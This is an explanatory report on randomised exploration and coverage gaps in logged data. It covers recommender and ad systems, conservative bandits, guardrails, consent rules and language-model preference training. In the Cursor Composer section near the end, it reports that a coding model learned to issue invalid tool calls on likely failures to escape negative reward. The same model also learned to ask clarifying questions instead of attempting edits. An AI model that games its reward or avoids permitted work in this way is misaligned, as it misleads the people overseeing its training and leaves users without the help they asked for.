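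A 50% range has a standard deviation of about 29%, nearly six times Meta's. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much was lost through this randomisation or what share of traffic it covered, although the three logs together contain about 650 million usable records.

Their evidence for the value of a wide range comes from a model that predicts how users and advertisers will respond to an offer. They trained one version on the full log and another only on offers within 20% of the usual value. On the full range of offers, the average error in predicted advertising revenue was 32% for the first version and 61% for the second. On records outside its training range, the second version's error reached 99%. Some of this difference may come from the second version having less data, since the 20% band contains only about 40% of the offers and they also cut off each user's session at the first offer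 outside it.

The two versions gave nearly the same estimates for new policies whose average offers stayed within the narrow band. But for a policy that made much lower offers, the version trained on the narrow band overestimated both revenue and cost, and underestimated profit. This is a production example of the kind of extrapolation error described in the second section.

In Douyin's live tests, a policy that also learned from simulated responses earned 8.0% more profit per user than TD3+BC, a simpler offline method that stays close to the logged actions. In a later test, plain implicit Q-learning earned 6.6% less profit than the policy that used simulated responses. Douyin trained all these policies on logs that included random offers, so the tests compare ways of using the data. To measure what the random offers contributed, Douyin would have had to train the same algorithm on a log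 without them.

### Uniform choice among Airbnb photos

Airbnb had even less data. Hosts upload dozens of photos of a property and choose one as the cover. More than 90% of the photos had never been a cover, so the company had no click data for them as covers. Hosts sometimes change the cover, but often change the price or description at the same time.

*OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb collected the missing data. For 10% of displays, the system chose among a property's approved photos with equal probability, and for the rest it used the photo it currently rated best. After five weeks, the researchers trained a model to predict which of two photos would get more clicks. It was right for 68% of pairs, while the hosts' own choices were right for 57%.

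In a three-week test with about 10 million visitors, the model's covers raised clicks on the home page by 1.5% compared with the hosts' covers (95% interval 1.3% to 1.8%). This is a much larger gain than Meta's or YouTube's, but those companies were improving systems that engineers had already tuned, while Airbnb was replacing a single choice by each host.

Guy and colleagues don't report how many clicks were lost to the random displays. If random photos had received 5% fewer clicks than the covers they replaced, total clicks would have been 0.5% lower for 35 days. A 1.5% gain would make up for that loss in about 12 days. The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on how good the approved photos were.

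The researchers also compared the trained model with Thompson sampling, a live learning algorithm that adjusts how often it shows each photo as it gathers evidence about that photo. The algorithm started with eight weeks of earlier data and updated every day. The trained model's photos got more clicks throughout an 18-day test, though its lead roughly halved. The model could apply what it learned from one photo to similar ones, which the live algorithm could not do because it kept a separate record for each photo. For a company with nearly a billion photos, this ability to generalise is a strong reason to use random traffic as training data for a model, even if a live algorithm eventually performs as well.

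### How much exploration do users tolerate?

*Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) studied exploration from the user's side, using a movie recommender that explored by suggesting random films. Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, suggests showing only popular films as a possible refinement.

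Microsoft reports that exploration had little effect on people's short-term satisfaction as long as there wasn't too much of it. This agrees with the small losses at YouTube, where exploration also took up only part of what users saw. A viewer who dislikes one suggestion can pick another from the same page.

Recommending a random film from a catalogue is also fairly low-risk. Chen and colleagues considered uniform exploration unacceptable at YouTube because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations, and they cite Schnabel and colleagues' work on its drawbacks. We can infer even less from movie suggestions about decisions that users can't ignore, such as how a program spends an advertiser's money.

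A small average loss can also hide serious harm to a few people. The 2% slice for new videos lost 0.19% of engagement. That could mean that everyone found the page very slightly worse, or that about one user in 500 stopped using it while the rest noticed nothing. A company would need to know how the losses were distributed across users to tell which happened, and the YouTube figures don't show this.

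### Clicks and profit are not the same as benefit

All these systems measured success by what users did or what the company earned. A randomised slice helps a learner increase whatever reward the log records. If that reward is a poor measure of what users want, better coverage can make the policy worse for them.

Airbnb found a similar gap when it moved from the home page to search results. Covers chosen for predicted clicks raised clicks by 0.32%, but the number of visitors who booked rose by only 0.075%, which wasn't significant (−0.14% to 0.29%). The researchers' analysis indicated that the extra clicks mostly moved bookings from one property to another. A different version matched the cover to the guest's search, for example by showing the pool to someone who had asked for one. It raised the number of visitors who booked by 0.35%, although clicks didn't rise significantly.

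Guy and colleagues conclude that matching photos to the search can matter more than maximising clicks, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The interval for the 0.35% gain runs from 0.01% to 0.69%, and the difference between the two versions' effects on bookings is well within the margin of error. The two tests also covered different searches.

Choosing photos by clicks can also favour misleading ones. A picture of a nearby beach might attract more guests than one of the flat, and click data alone would not reveal the problem because guests would be disappointed only on arrival. Airbnb therefore used an AI model to compare each riskier photo with the property's description. In a check of 1,000 candidate photos, removing this step let through about five times as many unrepresentative ones.

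YouTube's measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. One change to the learning method left viewing time about the same but increased the number of videos watched by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. Their next change increased viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%, and they considered that an improvement too. They may be right in both cases, but neither viewing time nor the number of videos watched directly measures whether people were glad to have spent the time.

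At Douyin, the benefit went mainly to the company. In the test with the 8% rise in profit, users saw almost exactly as many advertisements as before, and neither their total bonuses nor Douyin's longer-term user metrics changed significantly. The new policy therefore doesn't seem to have harmed users, but those who received low random offers bore part of the cost of improving it and gained little or nothing in return.

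### Which results get published?

None of these reports describes a slice whose data failed to improve the system. Companies have little reason to write up a project they abandoned, so the published gains are probably larger than a typical team should expect.

Suppose many companies try randomised slices, each slice has a true gain of 0.05%, and each company measures that gain with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. About 17% of the tests will find a statistically significant gain, and the average gain in those tests will be about 0.125%. If only those companies publish, the average published gain will be two and a half times the true one.

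Repeated tests offer some protection. Meta had already launched its new policy when it ran the second test, so the launch decision didn't depend on that result, and the estimate barely changed. Airbnb's 1.5% is far too large relative to its margin of error to be due to chance. YouTube's 0.07% is less certain, because it is small and comes from one experiment with no published margin of error.

Costs are also reported selectively. Of the four companies, Airbnb and Douyin used the widest variation, but neither published what it cost. Even the Bing experiment, which had a control group, couldn't rule out a small loss of revenue.

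Outsiders can use public logs to check some of the effects of randomisation. With the log from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, for example, anyone can calculate how many clicks uniform random choice gained or lost compared with the shop's other policy. Researchers can also train new policies on the random records and estimate their value, but only the company can test those policies on its customers to find out whether the estimated gains are real.

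## What limits keep exploratory traffic from harming users?

YouTube's figures for average loss couldn't rule out serious harm to a few people. To prevent this, a team needs to limit the harm to any one person as well as the average loss. Both kinds of limit keep some records out of the log.

### Forbidden actions, safe ranges and maximum steps

The simplest limit is to rule out an action before the random draw. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, sends some of its suggestions at random. The algorithm in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) never sends a suggestion when sensors indicate that the person might be driving. It also records the person as unavailable, so analysts can distinguish these moments from those when the random draw selected "send nothing". The log therefore contains no data on suggestions to drivers, but no sensible policy would send them.

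Other exclusions lose more useful information. If a shop forbids discounts above 20% because its managers expect them to lose money, it will never collect the data needed to test that expectation.

For numerical settings, engineers can set a safe range, a maximum change per step, or both. A maximum step prevents sudden changes and gives people time to react, but it doesn't limit the total change. For example, a price that rises by 2% a day will be 81% higher after 30 days. For this reason, the random walk in Google's cooling experiment had a fixed range as well as a maximum step.

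A team can also restrict the form of the policy it deploys. At Meta, Korenkevych and colleagues used neural networks in training but deployed only the existing bidding formula with new parameter values. Advertisers could still understand how the system bid for them, but the restriction ruled out any better policy that the formula couldn't express.

### A floor under total reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its landing page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If μ₀ is the expected reward of the current page and μ(aₛ) that of the page shown in round s, the company requires

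μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every round t

where α is the share of reward it is willing to lose, here 0.1. The difference between the two sides is a budget for exploration. Each round with the current page adds αμ₀ to it, and a poor alternative uses some of it up.

The program doesn't know the alternatives' true rewards, so it works with confidence intervals. In each round it takes three steps:

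1. Find the action with the highest plausible reward.
2. Calculate what the budget would be after trying that action, if it and every alternative tried so far had their lowest plausible rewards.
3. Try the action if that budget is zero or more. Otherwise use the current page.

Suppose the current page earns 0.5 per visitor. Each visitor who sees it adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the budget. An untried page might earn nothing, so one trial could use up 0.45. The program therefore shows the current page to nine visitors, tries the new page on the tenth, and repeats. As trials accumulate, the new page's lowest plausible reward rises above zero, so the program can try it more often.

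The table shows this rule applied to a single alternative. It uses one of Wu and colleagues' formulas for the confidence interval, which puts the true reward within √(2 ln(s³/0.05)/s) of the average observed reward after s trials. For simplicity, the example assumes that the average always equals the true reward.

| | New page earns 0.6 | New page earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before its lowest plausible reward exceeds zero | 93 | 478 |
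| Visitors before the program settles on the better page | 2,100 | 9,700 |
| Of these, visitors who saw the current page | 1,470 | 8,500 |
| Reward lost compared with always using the better page | 147 | 243 |

When the new page is worse, the total loss never exceeds about 5% of what the current page would have earned. This is half of what the company allowed, because the rule is designed for the worst possible page and this one is only fairly bad.

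When the new page is better, the program loses reward by showing the current page to stay within the allowed loss. If the company allowed a loss of only 1%, the program would show the current page about 23,200 times before settling on the new one, and the lost reward would rise from 147 to about 2,320.

Theorists call the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action regret. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their rule keeps the floor and has a regret over n rounds of at most a constant times

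√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where K is the number of alternatives and L grows only with the logarithm of n. √(nKL) is the ordinary cost of learning, and KL/(αμ₀) is the price of the floor. On the hardest problems, every algorithm that keeps the floor has a regret of at least about K/(51αμ₀), even if the floor only has to hold in the final round. A simpler plan is to use the current page until the budget could cover the worst possible cost of learning, then explore freely. That multiplies the ordinary cost by roughly 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example.

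Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the rule to choices that depend on the situation, such as personalised advertisements. They assume that rewards are linear in known features. Their algorithm explores only if the floor would hold for every plausible set of coefficients, and they prove that the number of rounds in which it falls back on the baseline eventually stops growing. In a simulation with 100 actions and the tenth-best as the baseline, an ordinary learning algorithm often broke the floor in the first 1,000 rounds, while theirs never did.

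Kazerouni and colleagues assume that the company knows its baseline's reward from old records, but they warn that those records may identify the coefficients only "in a limited subspace". The program therefore still has to treat unfamiliar actions as potentially worthless. According to *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), the method is often too cautious in practice and uses the baseline for a very long time before exploring.

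### Whose reward does the floor protect?

A floor on total reward protects the company's revenue, but it doesn't limit how bad any one visitor's experience can be. In the example, reward from the nine visitors who see the ordinary page offsets the risk taken with the tenth.

Other versions of the floor give different guarantees. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards actually received instead of their expected values, which also protects the company against bad luck. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. This comes closer to protecting individuals, but an expected reward is an average, so an action that slightly helps 99 people and seriously harms one could meet this requirement.

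A floor on every action also makes exploration much harder. There is no budget for losses, so the program can't try an action that might earn nothing. Engineers need some reason other than a trial to believe that an action is acceptable. For example, suppose the baseline price earns a reward of 0.5 and the floor is 90% of that, or 0.45. If engineers know that a $1 change in price never changes the reward by more than 0.02, the program can try prices within $2.50 of the baseline price. It can't try prices further away until new measurements justify a wider range.

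In a sequence of decisions, an action that looks harmless now can cause losses later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that no learner can guarantee that its actual rewards will never fall below those the baseline would have received.

These methods also produce logs that are hard to analyse. Wu and colleagues' program always makes the same choice after the same history, so every propensity is 0 or 1 and importance weighting doesn't work. Zhu and Kveton point out that learning algorithms send little traffic to actions that have done badly, and that simple averages from such data can be biased. An action that does badly by chance in its first few trials may never be tried again, so its average stays low. Their design avoids this by keeping the probabilities fixed during data collection.

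### Staged rollout and rare harms

A team can also start with very few users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. At each stage it watches guardrail metrics (measures of harm such as crashes, complaints or closed accounts) and stops the experiment if any of them passes a preset limit.

If a harm never happens without the change and affects a share p of the people exposed to the change, the chance of seeing no cases among n exposed people is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np = 3. So if 10,000 people show no cases, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A next stage of 100,000 people should then produce at most about 30 cases. Increasing the size tenfold each time therefore limits the likely damage at the next stage, provided that the harm appears quickly and somebody records it.

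Most harms also have other causes, which makes it harder to detect those that exploration causes. Suppose a service has 10 million users and exposes a 1% slice, or 100,000 people, to a change that doubles the rate of some harm. The team estimates the normal rate from the other users. It raises an alarm if the slice has so many cases that a harmless change would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least that many.

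| Normal rate | Expected cases in the slice, normally and with the change | Chance of an alarm | Extra people harmed if the change reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 and 200 | Nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 and 20 | 84% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 and 2 | 14% | 100 |

The slice would probably miss the rarest harm, even though a full launch would affect 100 more people. Smaller increases are also easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 cases per 100,000 people, the team would need about 6.4 million people in the slice. If the slice is 1% of traffic, the service would need about 640 million users.

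Randomising among many actions makes harm even harder to detect. If the slice divides its 100,000 people evenly among 100 actions, only 1,000 people see each action. An action that harms one in 1,000 people on average has a 37% chance of harming no one during the experiment.

Teams usually check their guardrails repeatedly, and this increases the number of false alarms. With an ordinary 5% test, checking after each of 20 equal batches of data gives a harmless change about a 25% chance of setting off an alarm. A sequential test avoids this. If m is the number of cases the team would normally expect by now, and x is the number it has seen, it can stop the experiment as soon as

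2^x · e^(−m) ≥ 20

The left side is the probability of the observed count if the change doubles the rate, divided by its probability if the change has no effect. If the change is harmless, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. For example, 16 cases where 8 would be normal give a ratio of 2¹⁶ · e⁻⁸ ≈ 22, so the experiment stops.

Stopping a test early protects users, but it leaves few records of the action that triggered the stop. If a team tests 100 harmless actions this way, it could wrongly stop up to five of them on average. Unless the team tests those actions again, it won't have the data to correct the mistakes.

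### Bounded probabilities in health trials

Some mobile-health trials randomise much more than companies do because the options being compared are mild, even though health researchers usually need an ethics board's approval and each participant's consent. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first HeartSteps trial, in which the app sent an activity suggestion with a probability of 0.6 at each decision and otherwise sent nothing.

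The second trial used a learning algorithm designed to keep the probability between fixed bounds. If p is the algorithm's estimate of the chance that a suggestion is better than none, the probability of sending one is

min(0.8, max(0.1, p))

*Personalized HeartSteps* kept the probability of sending a suggestion to an available person between 0.1 and 0.8. There were five decisions a day, so someone who was always available would get between 0.5 and 4 suggestions a day on average. The paper set these bounds so that researchers could evaluate other policies afterwards and so that the algorithm would keep learning instead of settling permanently on one choice. The bounds also limit the importance weight for a single decision to 10 when the app sends a suggestion and 5 when it doesn't.

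Because of the bounds, the app withholds a suggestion 20% of the time even when it is almost certainly helpful, and sends one 10% of the time even when it is almost certainly unhelpful. Gazi and colleagues think this probably reduced the short-term benefit to participants but made the data more useful for designing the next trial.

To limit the burden on participants, HeartSteps also kept a running score of recent suggestions. At each decision, the algorithm multiplied the score by 0.95 and added 1 if the person had received a suggestion since the last decision. Data from the first trial indicated that suggestions worked less well when this score was high, so the algorithm considered how another suggestion would affect later responses before sending it.

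Oralytics, a trial that used phone prompts to encourage people to brush their teeth, also kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1. The bounds were 0.1 and 0.9 in the pre-trial simulations described in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022). According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), the trial's bounds gave later analyses enough statistical power to answer scientific questions.

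In both trials, the bounds protect the data more than the participants. With a minimum probability of 0.1, the app keeps sending some prompts even when its estimates suggest they are useless. This is acceptable because an unnecessary reminder to brush one's teeth is a small nuisance. In a drug trial, the same minimum could force doctors to give a treatment that already looked harmful. Trella and colleagues say that when actions can have side effects, researchers restrict the options according to the participant's condition.

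The Oralytics researchers also set limits for too many and too few prompts, and staff checked the numbers every day. If the software selected an unreasonable number, it emailed the engineers immediately. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven faults during the trial, which enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. In two of them, the service that chose the prompts went down, affecting more than 20 participants. These participants continued to get prompts because their phones already held a schedule for the rest of the trial.

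When the system couldn't build a new schedule, it chose each prompt with probability 0.5, so the propensities were known even during a failure. For a program that spends advertisers' money, returning to the incumbent setting would be safer.

### Consent and who bears the risk

Oralytics participants had agreed to take part in a study, but most people in a commercial slice don't know that it exists. The best-known dispute about this concerns a Facebook experiment published in 2014 by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, of Facebook and Cornell University. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of a sample of users, in a study covering 689,003 people. Depending on the user, each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing.

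People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts and slightly more negative words. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Critics replied that agreeing to general terms is not informed consent to an experiment on one's emotions. The journal later published an expression of concern that users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

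The effect was tiny on average, but it may have been larger for a few people, such as users with depression. With informed consent, those people could have declined.

Consent also matters because the people who take the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A company can spread the risk by picking a new random 1% of users for the slice every week. Over a year, about 41% of users will be in the slice at least once, but few for more than a week or two. A fixed slice would expose the same 1% all year. Rotation is fairer to that 1%, but it involves many more users without their consent, and it can't reveal harms that take months to develop.

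Some companies might be tempted to leave their most valuable customers out of the slice, but that would shift all the risk to everyone else, and the slice's log would have no data on how the excluded customers respond.

The main reply to critics of these experiments is that the existing policy may itself be harmful. Companies often launch features for everyone without measuring their effects, and few people call that an experiment. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to comparing two options even when they would accept either one being imposed on everybody. On the news and sport website, the current rule picked the worse option for every visitor, and only random variation could reveal this.

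This reply is convincing when informed people don't know which option is better. It is weaker for a uniform draw from 100 actions, most of which nobody expects to work well. Randomising among a short list of plausible options is easier to defend, although it leaves more gaps in the log. The reply also doesn't justify secrecy, since a company can test its incumbent and still tell users about the test.

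### Which rules apply?

In the United States, the federal Common Rule requires ethics review and usually informed consent, but it mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that tests its own recommendations with its own money generally falls outside both. Maryland law extends the federal standards to all research on human subjects in the state, but lawyers disagree about whether ordinary product tests count as research.

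The National Institutes of Health funded Oralytics, so the researchers had to register the trial in advance, including the learning algorithm. A board at the University of California, Los Angeles approved the protocol and consent procedures. Most companies can change a randomised traffic slice whenever they like, but Trella and colleagues tried to avoid changing the algorithm during the trial because unplanned changes would make the results hard for others to reproduce.

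European law covers more commercial activity, but it doesn't generally require consent for product tests either. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks before launching features likely to affect them. It also requires them to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling, but that isn't a right to refuse randomised tests. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a consent rule for real-world tests of certain high-risk systems before launch, such as software for screening job applicants. A shop's product recommendations aren't on the Act's high-risk list.

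### The region that stays unknown

If a target policy would choose forbidden actions in 20% of its decisions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the inner interval from the fourth section stays 0.2 wide however long the experiment runs. Because the log contains no rewards for forbidden actions, we also can't use it to judge whether the limits were wise.

Expanding a safe range step by step can miss better options outside it. Suppose a shop earns $10 per visitor at a price of $100, $8.50 at $120 and $12 at $150. If every price must earn at least $9 per visitor, a program that raises the price in small steps will stop before $120 and never reach the better price of $150. A floor on total reward would let the program occasionally jump straight to $150, but this would expose the customers who saw that price to a risk that no measurement had yet justified.

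Gazi and colleagues write that in health apps, gaps in old data can make a new algorithm too cautious, but bold exploration can be unsafe where data is missing. One option is to ask volunteers to accept a wider range of settings. This would supply the missing data with their consent, but volunteers may respond differently from other users, so their data wouldn't fully show how others would respond.

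## Does the same problem arise when language models learn from user conversations?

A chatbot's log can have the same kind of gaps as an advertising or pricing log. The situation is the conversation so far, the action is the model's reply, and the reward is a measure of the reply's quality, such as a thumbs-up from the user. The behaviour policy is the deployed model at its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its replies are.

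A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.988 and 0.012 at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the more likely one. A company that lowers the temperature to make replies more consistent therefore also logs a narrower range of replies.

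Even at temperature 1, the log usually holds only one reply to each conversation, and long conversations almost never repeat word for word. The replies also share the model's habits. If the model begins nearly every answer to a health question with a warning, the log contains almost no data on how users respond to answers without one.

An engineer can have another model write a new reply to an old conversation, but can't know how the user would have reacted to it. Developers often score such replies with a reward model trained on people's judgements, but the reward model is least reliable for replies unlike those that people have rated.

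### Coverage of whole replies

A reply's propensity is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between policies compound, as they do in other sequences. If a target policy gives each token of a 500-token reply a probability 1% higher than the deployed model does, the whole reply is about 145 times as likely under the target policy (1.01⁵⁰⁰), even though the two policies look almost identical one token at a time.

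For this reason, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage over full replies. Let π be a policy that gives the replies we want and π̂ the model we have. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N, for a situation x and a reply y drawn from π

This is the share of wanted replies that π gives at least N times as often as the model does, so lower is better. They prove that if engineers draw about N replies from the model and keep the best, the success rate falls short of π's by roughly this share.

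For example, suppose each question has one right answer, which the model gives one time in 50 for 90% of questions and one time in 100,000 for the rest. The coverage profile at N = 200 is then 0.1. If we draw 200 replies to each question, we find the right answer to 98% of the easier questions and 0.2% of the harder ones, or about 88% overall. A log of 200 replies to each question would also lack the right answer to nearly all the harder questions, and a reward model can't select an answer that isn't in the log.

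Long replies don't always have poor coverage. In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio above, grew in proportion to reply length, but the coverage profile settled at about the same level for all three lengths tested.

### Why fixed comparisons need a broader log

Much of a chatbot's training uses comparisons, in which a person or another model sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study two ways of learning from a fixed set of comparisons:

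- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the comparisons. The language model then generates new replies, and the training program scores them and updates the model, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the recorded pairs.

Coverage here means the largest value of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), where π_ref is the starting model, which also produced the recorded replies. DPO needs this ratio to stay below some constant C for every possible policy π. RLHF needs a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, so its C is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller. In both cases, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to C√ε, where ε is the error in the learned rewards on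 the log.

A case with three replies shows where DPO goes wrong. Suppose the starting model gives replies A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people like A and B equally. For a pair in which someone preferred A, DPO minimises

−ln σ(β · [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β sets the strength of the pull towards the starting model. A policy that keeps the original probabilities makes the square bracket zero. So does one that gives A and B a tenth of the time each and C the other 80%. The two policies have the same loss, even if C is a terrible reply. RLHF would generate C during training and apply the penalty, which is infinite for a reply that the starting model never gives.

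Language models give almost any reply some tiny probability, so C is usually finite for DPO, but it can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. RLHF's guarantee is also limited, because Song and colleagues show that a policy can have a small KL divergence and still make some replies exponentially more likely than before. Generating new replies also adds no human judgements, because the reward model learned from the same fixed comparisons.

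Their hybrid method keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on newly generated replies, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still lower than that of full RLHF.

DPO can sometimes find a good reply that is missing from the log if replies share features. Suppose reply A is blunt, B is fairly polite and C is very polite, and the log shows that people prefer B to A but doesn't include C. A model whose scores are linear in politeness will raise the probability of C, which helps if people like C best. But if they find C grovelling, no comparison in the log would reveal the mistake.

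### How fresh replies improve coverage

If someone can judge new replies during training, coverage improves as the model improves. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that generates a new batch of replies from the latest model in each round. After one round, the model gives good replies more often, so the next batch contains more comparisons between good replies.

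They prove that learning from the starting model's replies alone can require on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get an error of at most ε. With fresh batches, the number is the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε), ignoring constants and smaller factors. Here R is the limit on how far the target can be from the starting model. If C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 39,000 comparisons instead of a million. But the first batch still has to contain about C comparisons, since it comes from the starting model.

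In their chat experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a 32.0% win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model judges the replies. DPO on a fixed set of scored replies raised the win rate to 41.3%. With fresh replies in each round, it was 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Some of the gain may come from having three sets of scored replies instead of one.

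In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested how recent the training replies need to be. They trained a similar Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated them.

| How often the generating copy changed | AlpacaEval win rate | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
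| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 training steps | – | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Slightly old replies worked about as well as fresh ones. The size of the chat gain depends on the judge. With a different judge, the offline model scored 38.3% and the fully online model scored 60.1%.

Replies from a different model can be less useful still. *CroCo* (2026) trained a multilingual model on preference data from another model, and the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. One reason may be that the model being trained would rarely write such replies itself. On 2,000 prompts, every model tested in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) gave its own replies higher probabilities than those in the dataset.

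A team that collects fresh replies may not need deliberate exploration as well. Kim and colleagues' fast convergence doesn't require any, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that following the current estimates can be efficient. The KL penalty helps to explain this. With rewards between 0 and M, the best penalised policy holds each reply's probability within a factor of e^(M/β) of its probability under the starting model, so it keeps some of the starting model's variety.

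The same limit makes it harder to learn replies that the starting model almost never gives. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does, because the training depends on what the model produces. Kim and colleagues therefore propose drawing half of each batch from a design that covers the features of possible replies evenly. They prove that this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, but their experiments test other methods.

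### Products that retrain on their users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has used live reactions to train two of its models. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

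0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%.

The training method uses a policy's own random choices to estimate how to improve it. Once the model changes, the old records no longer reflect its choices, so Cursor deploys the new version to collect more. At the time of the report, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

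When a model shows no suggestion, there is no record of whether the user would have accepted one. If the model wrongly stops making suggestions in some type of file, new data won't correct the mistake unless the model still sometimes shows suggestions there at random.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, updates the model, checks it on test suites and deploys it. The short cycle keeps the data close to the current policy. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The report gives no margins of error.

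Missing records caused a problem here too. Composer works by calling tools, for tasks such as reading a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never gave it a negative reward. This resembles the flaw in the first section, where a policy that avoided every logged action got a perfect score. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

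Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward. Better coverage would not have prevented the problem, because the reward favoured asking questions.

### Choosing which model answers

A router sends each request to one of several language models, usually to save money on easy tasks. Its log records only the chosen model's result. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that the old router's choices also confound comparisons between models, just as the doctors' choices confounded comparisons between kidney stone treatments.

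O'Keefe and Volkov, in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, report that users responded well on 96% of the requests that Cursor's difficulty predictor rated easiest and 71% of those it rated hardest. Two equally good models could therefore look 25 percentage points apart if one received only the easiest requests and the other only the hardest.

Random routing removes this confounding. NVIDIA's *Random Routing* documents a tool that picks a model with fixed probabilities, without reading the prompt. In its example, about 30% of requests go to a strong model. Suppose the other 70% go to a cheaper one, and a team wants to evaluate a policy that would send the harder half of requests to the strong model and the easier half to the cheaper one. The weights are 1/0.3 and 1/0.7, and the effective sample size is

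n / (0.5/0.3 + 0.5/0.7) = 0.42n

This example keeps 42% of the log, far more than most of the earlier ones, because there are only two actions. The main drawback is that some users with hard requests get the weaker model.

A team can also run several models on the same request. GitHub trains the router for its Copilot coding assistant on queries with scored replies from both a weaker and a stronger model, according to its *Getting more from each token*. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes a shadow evaluation, which copies a sample of live requests to a router under test and has another model compare the two replies with their sources hidden. Users never see the extra replies, so the replies can't harm them, but the team doesn't learn how users would react to them. The router in *OrcaRouter* (2026) learns first from every model's results and then, if its operators allow updates,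 from the chosen model's result alone.

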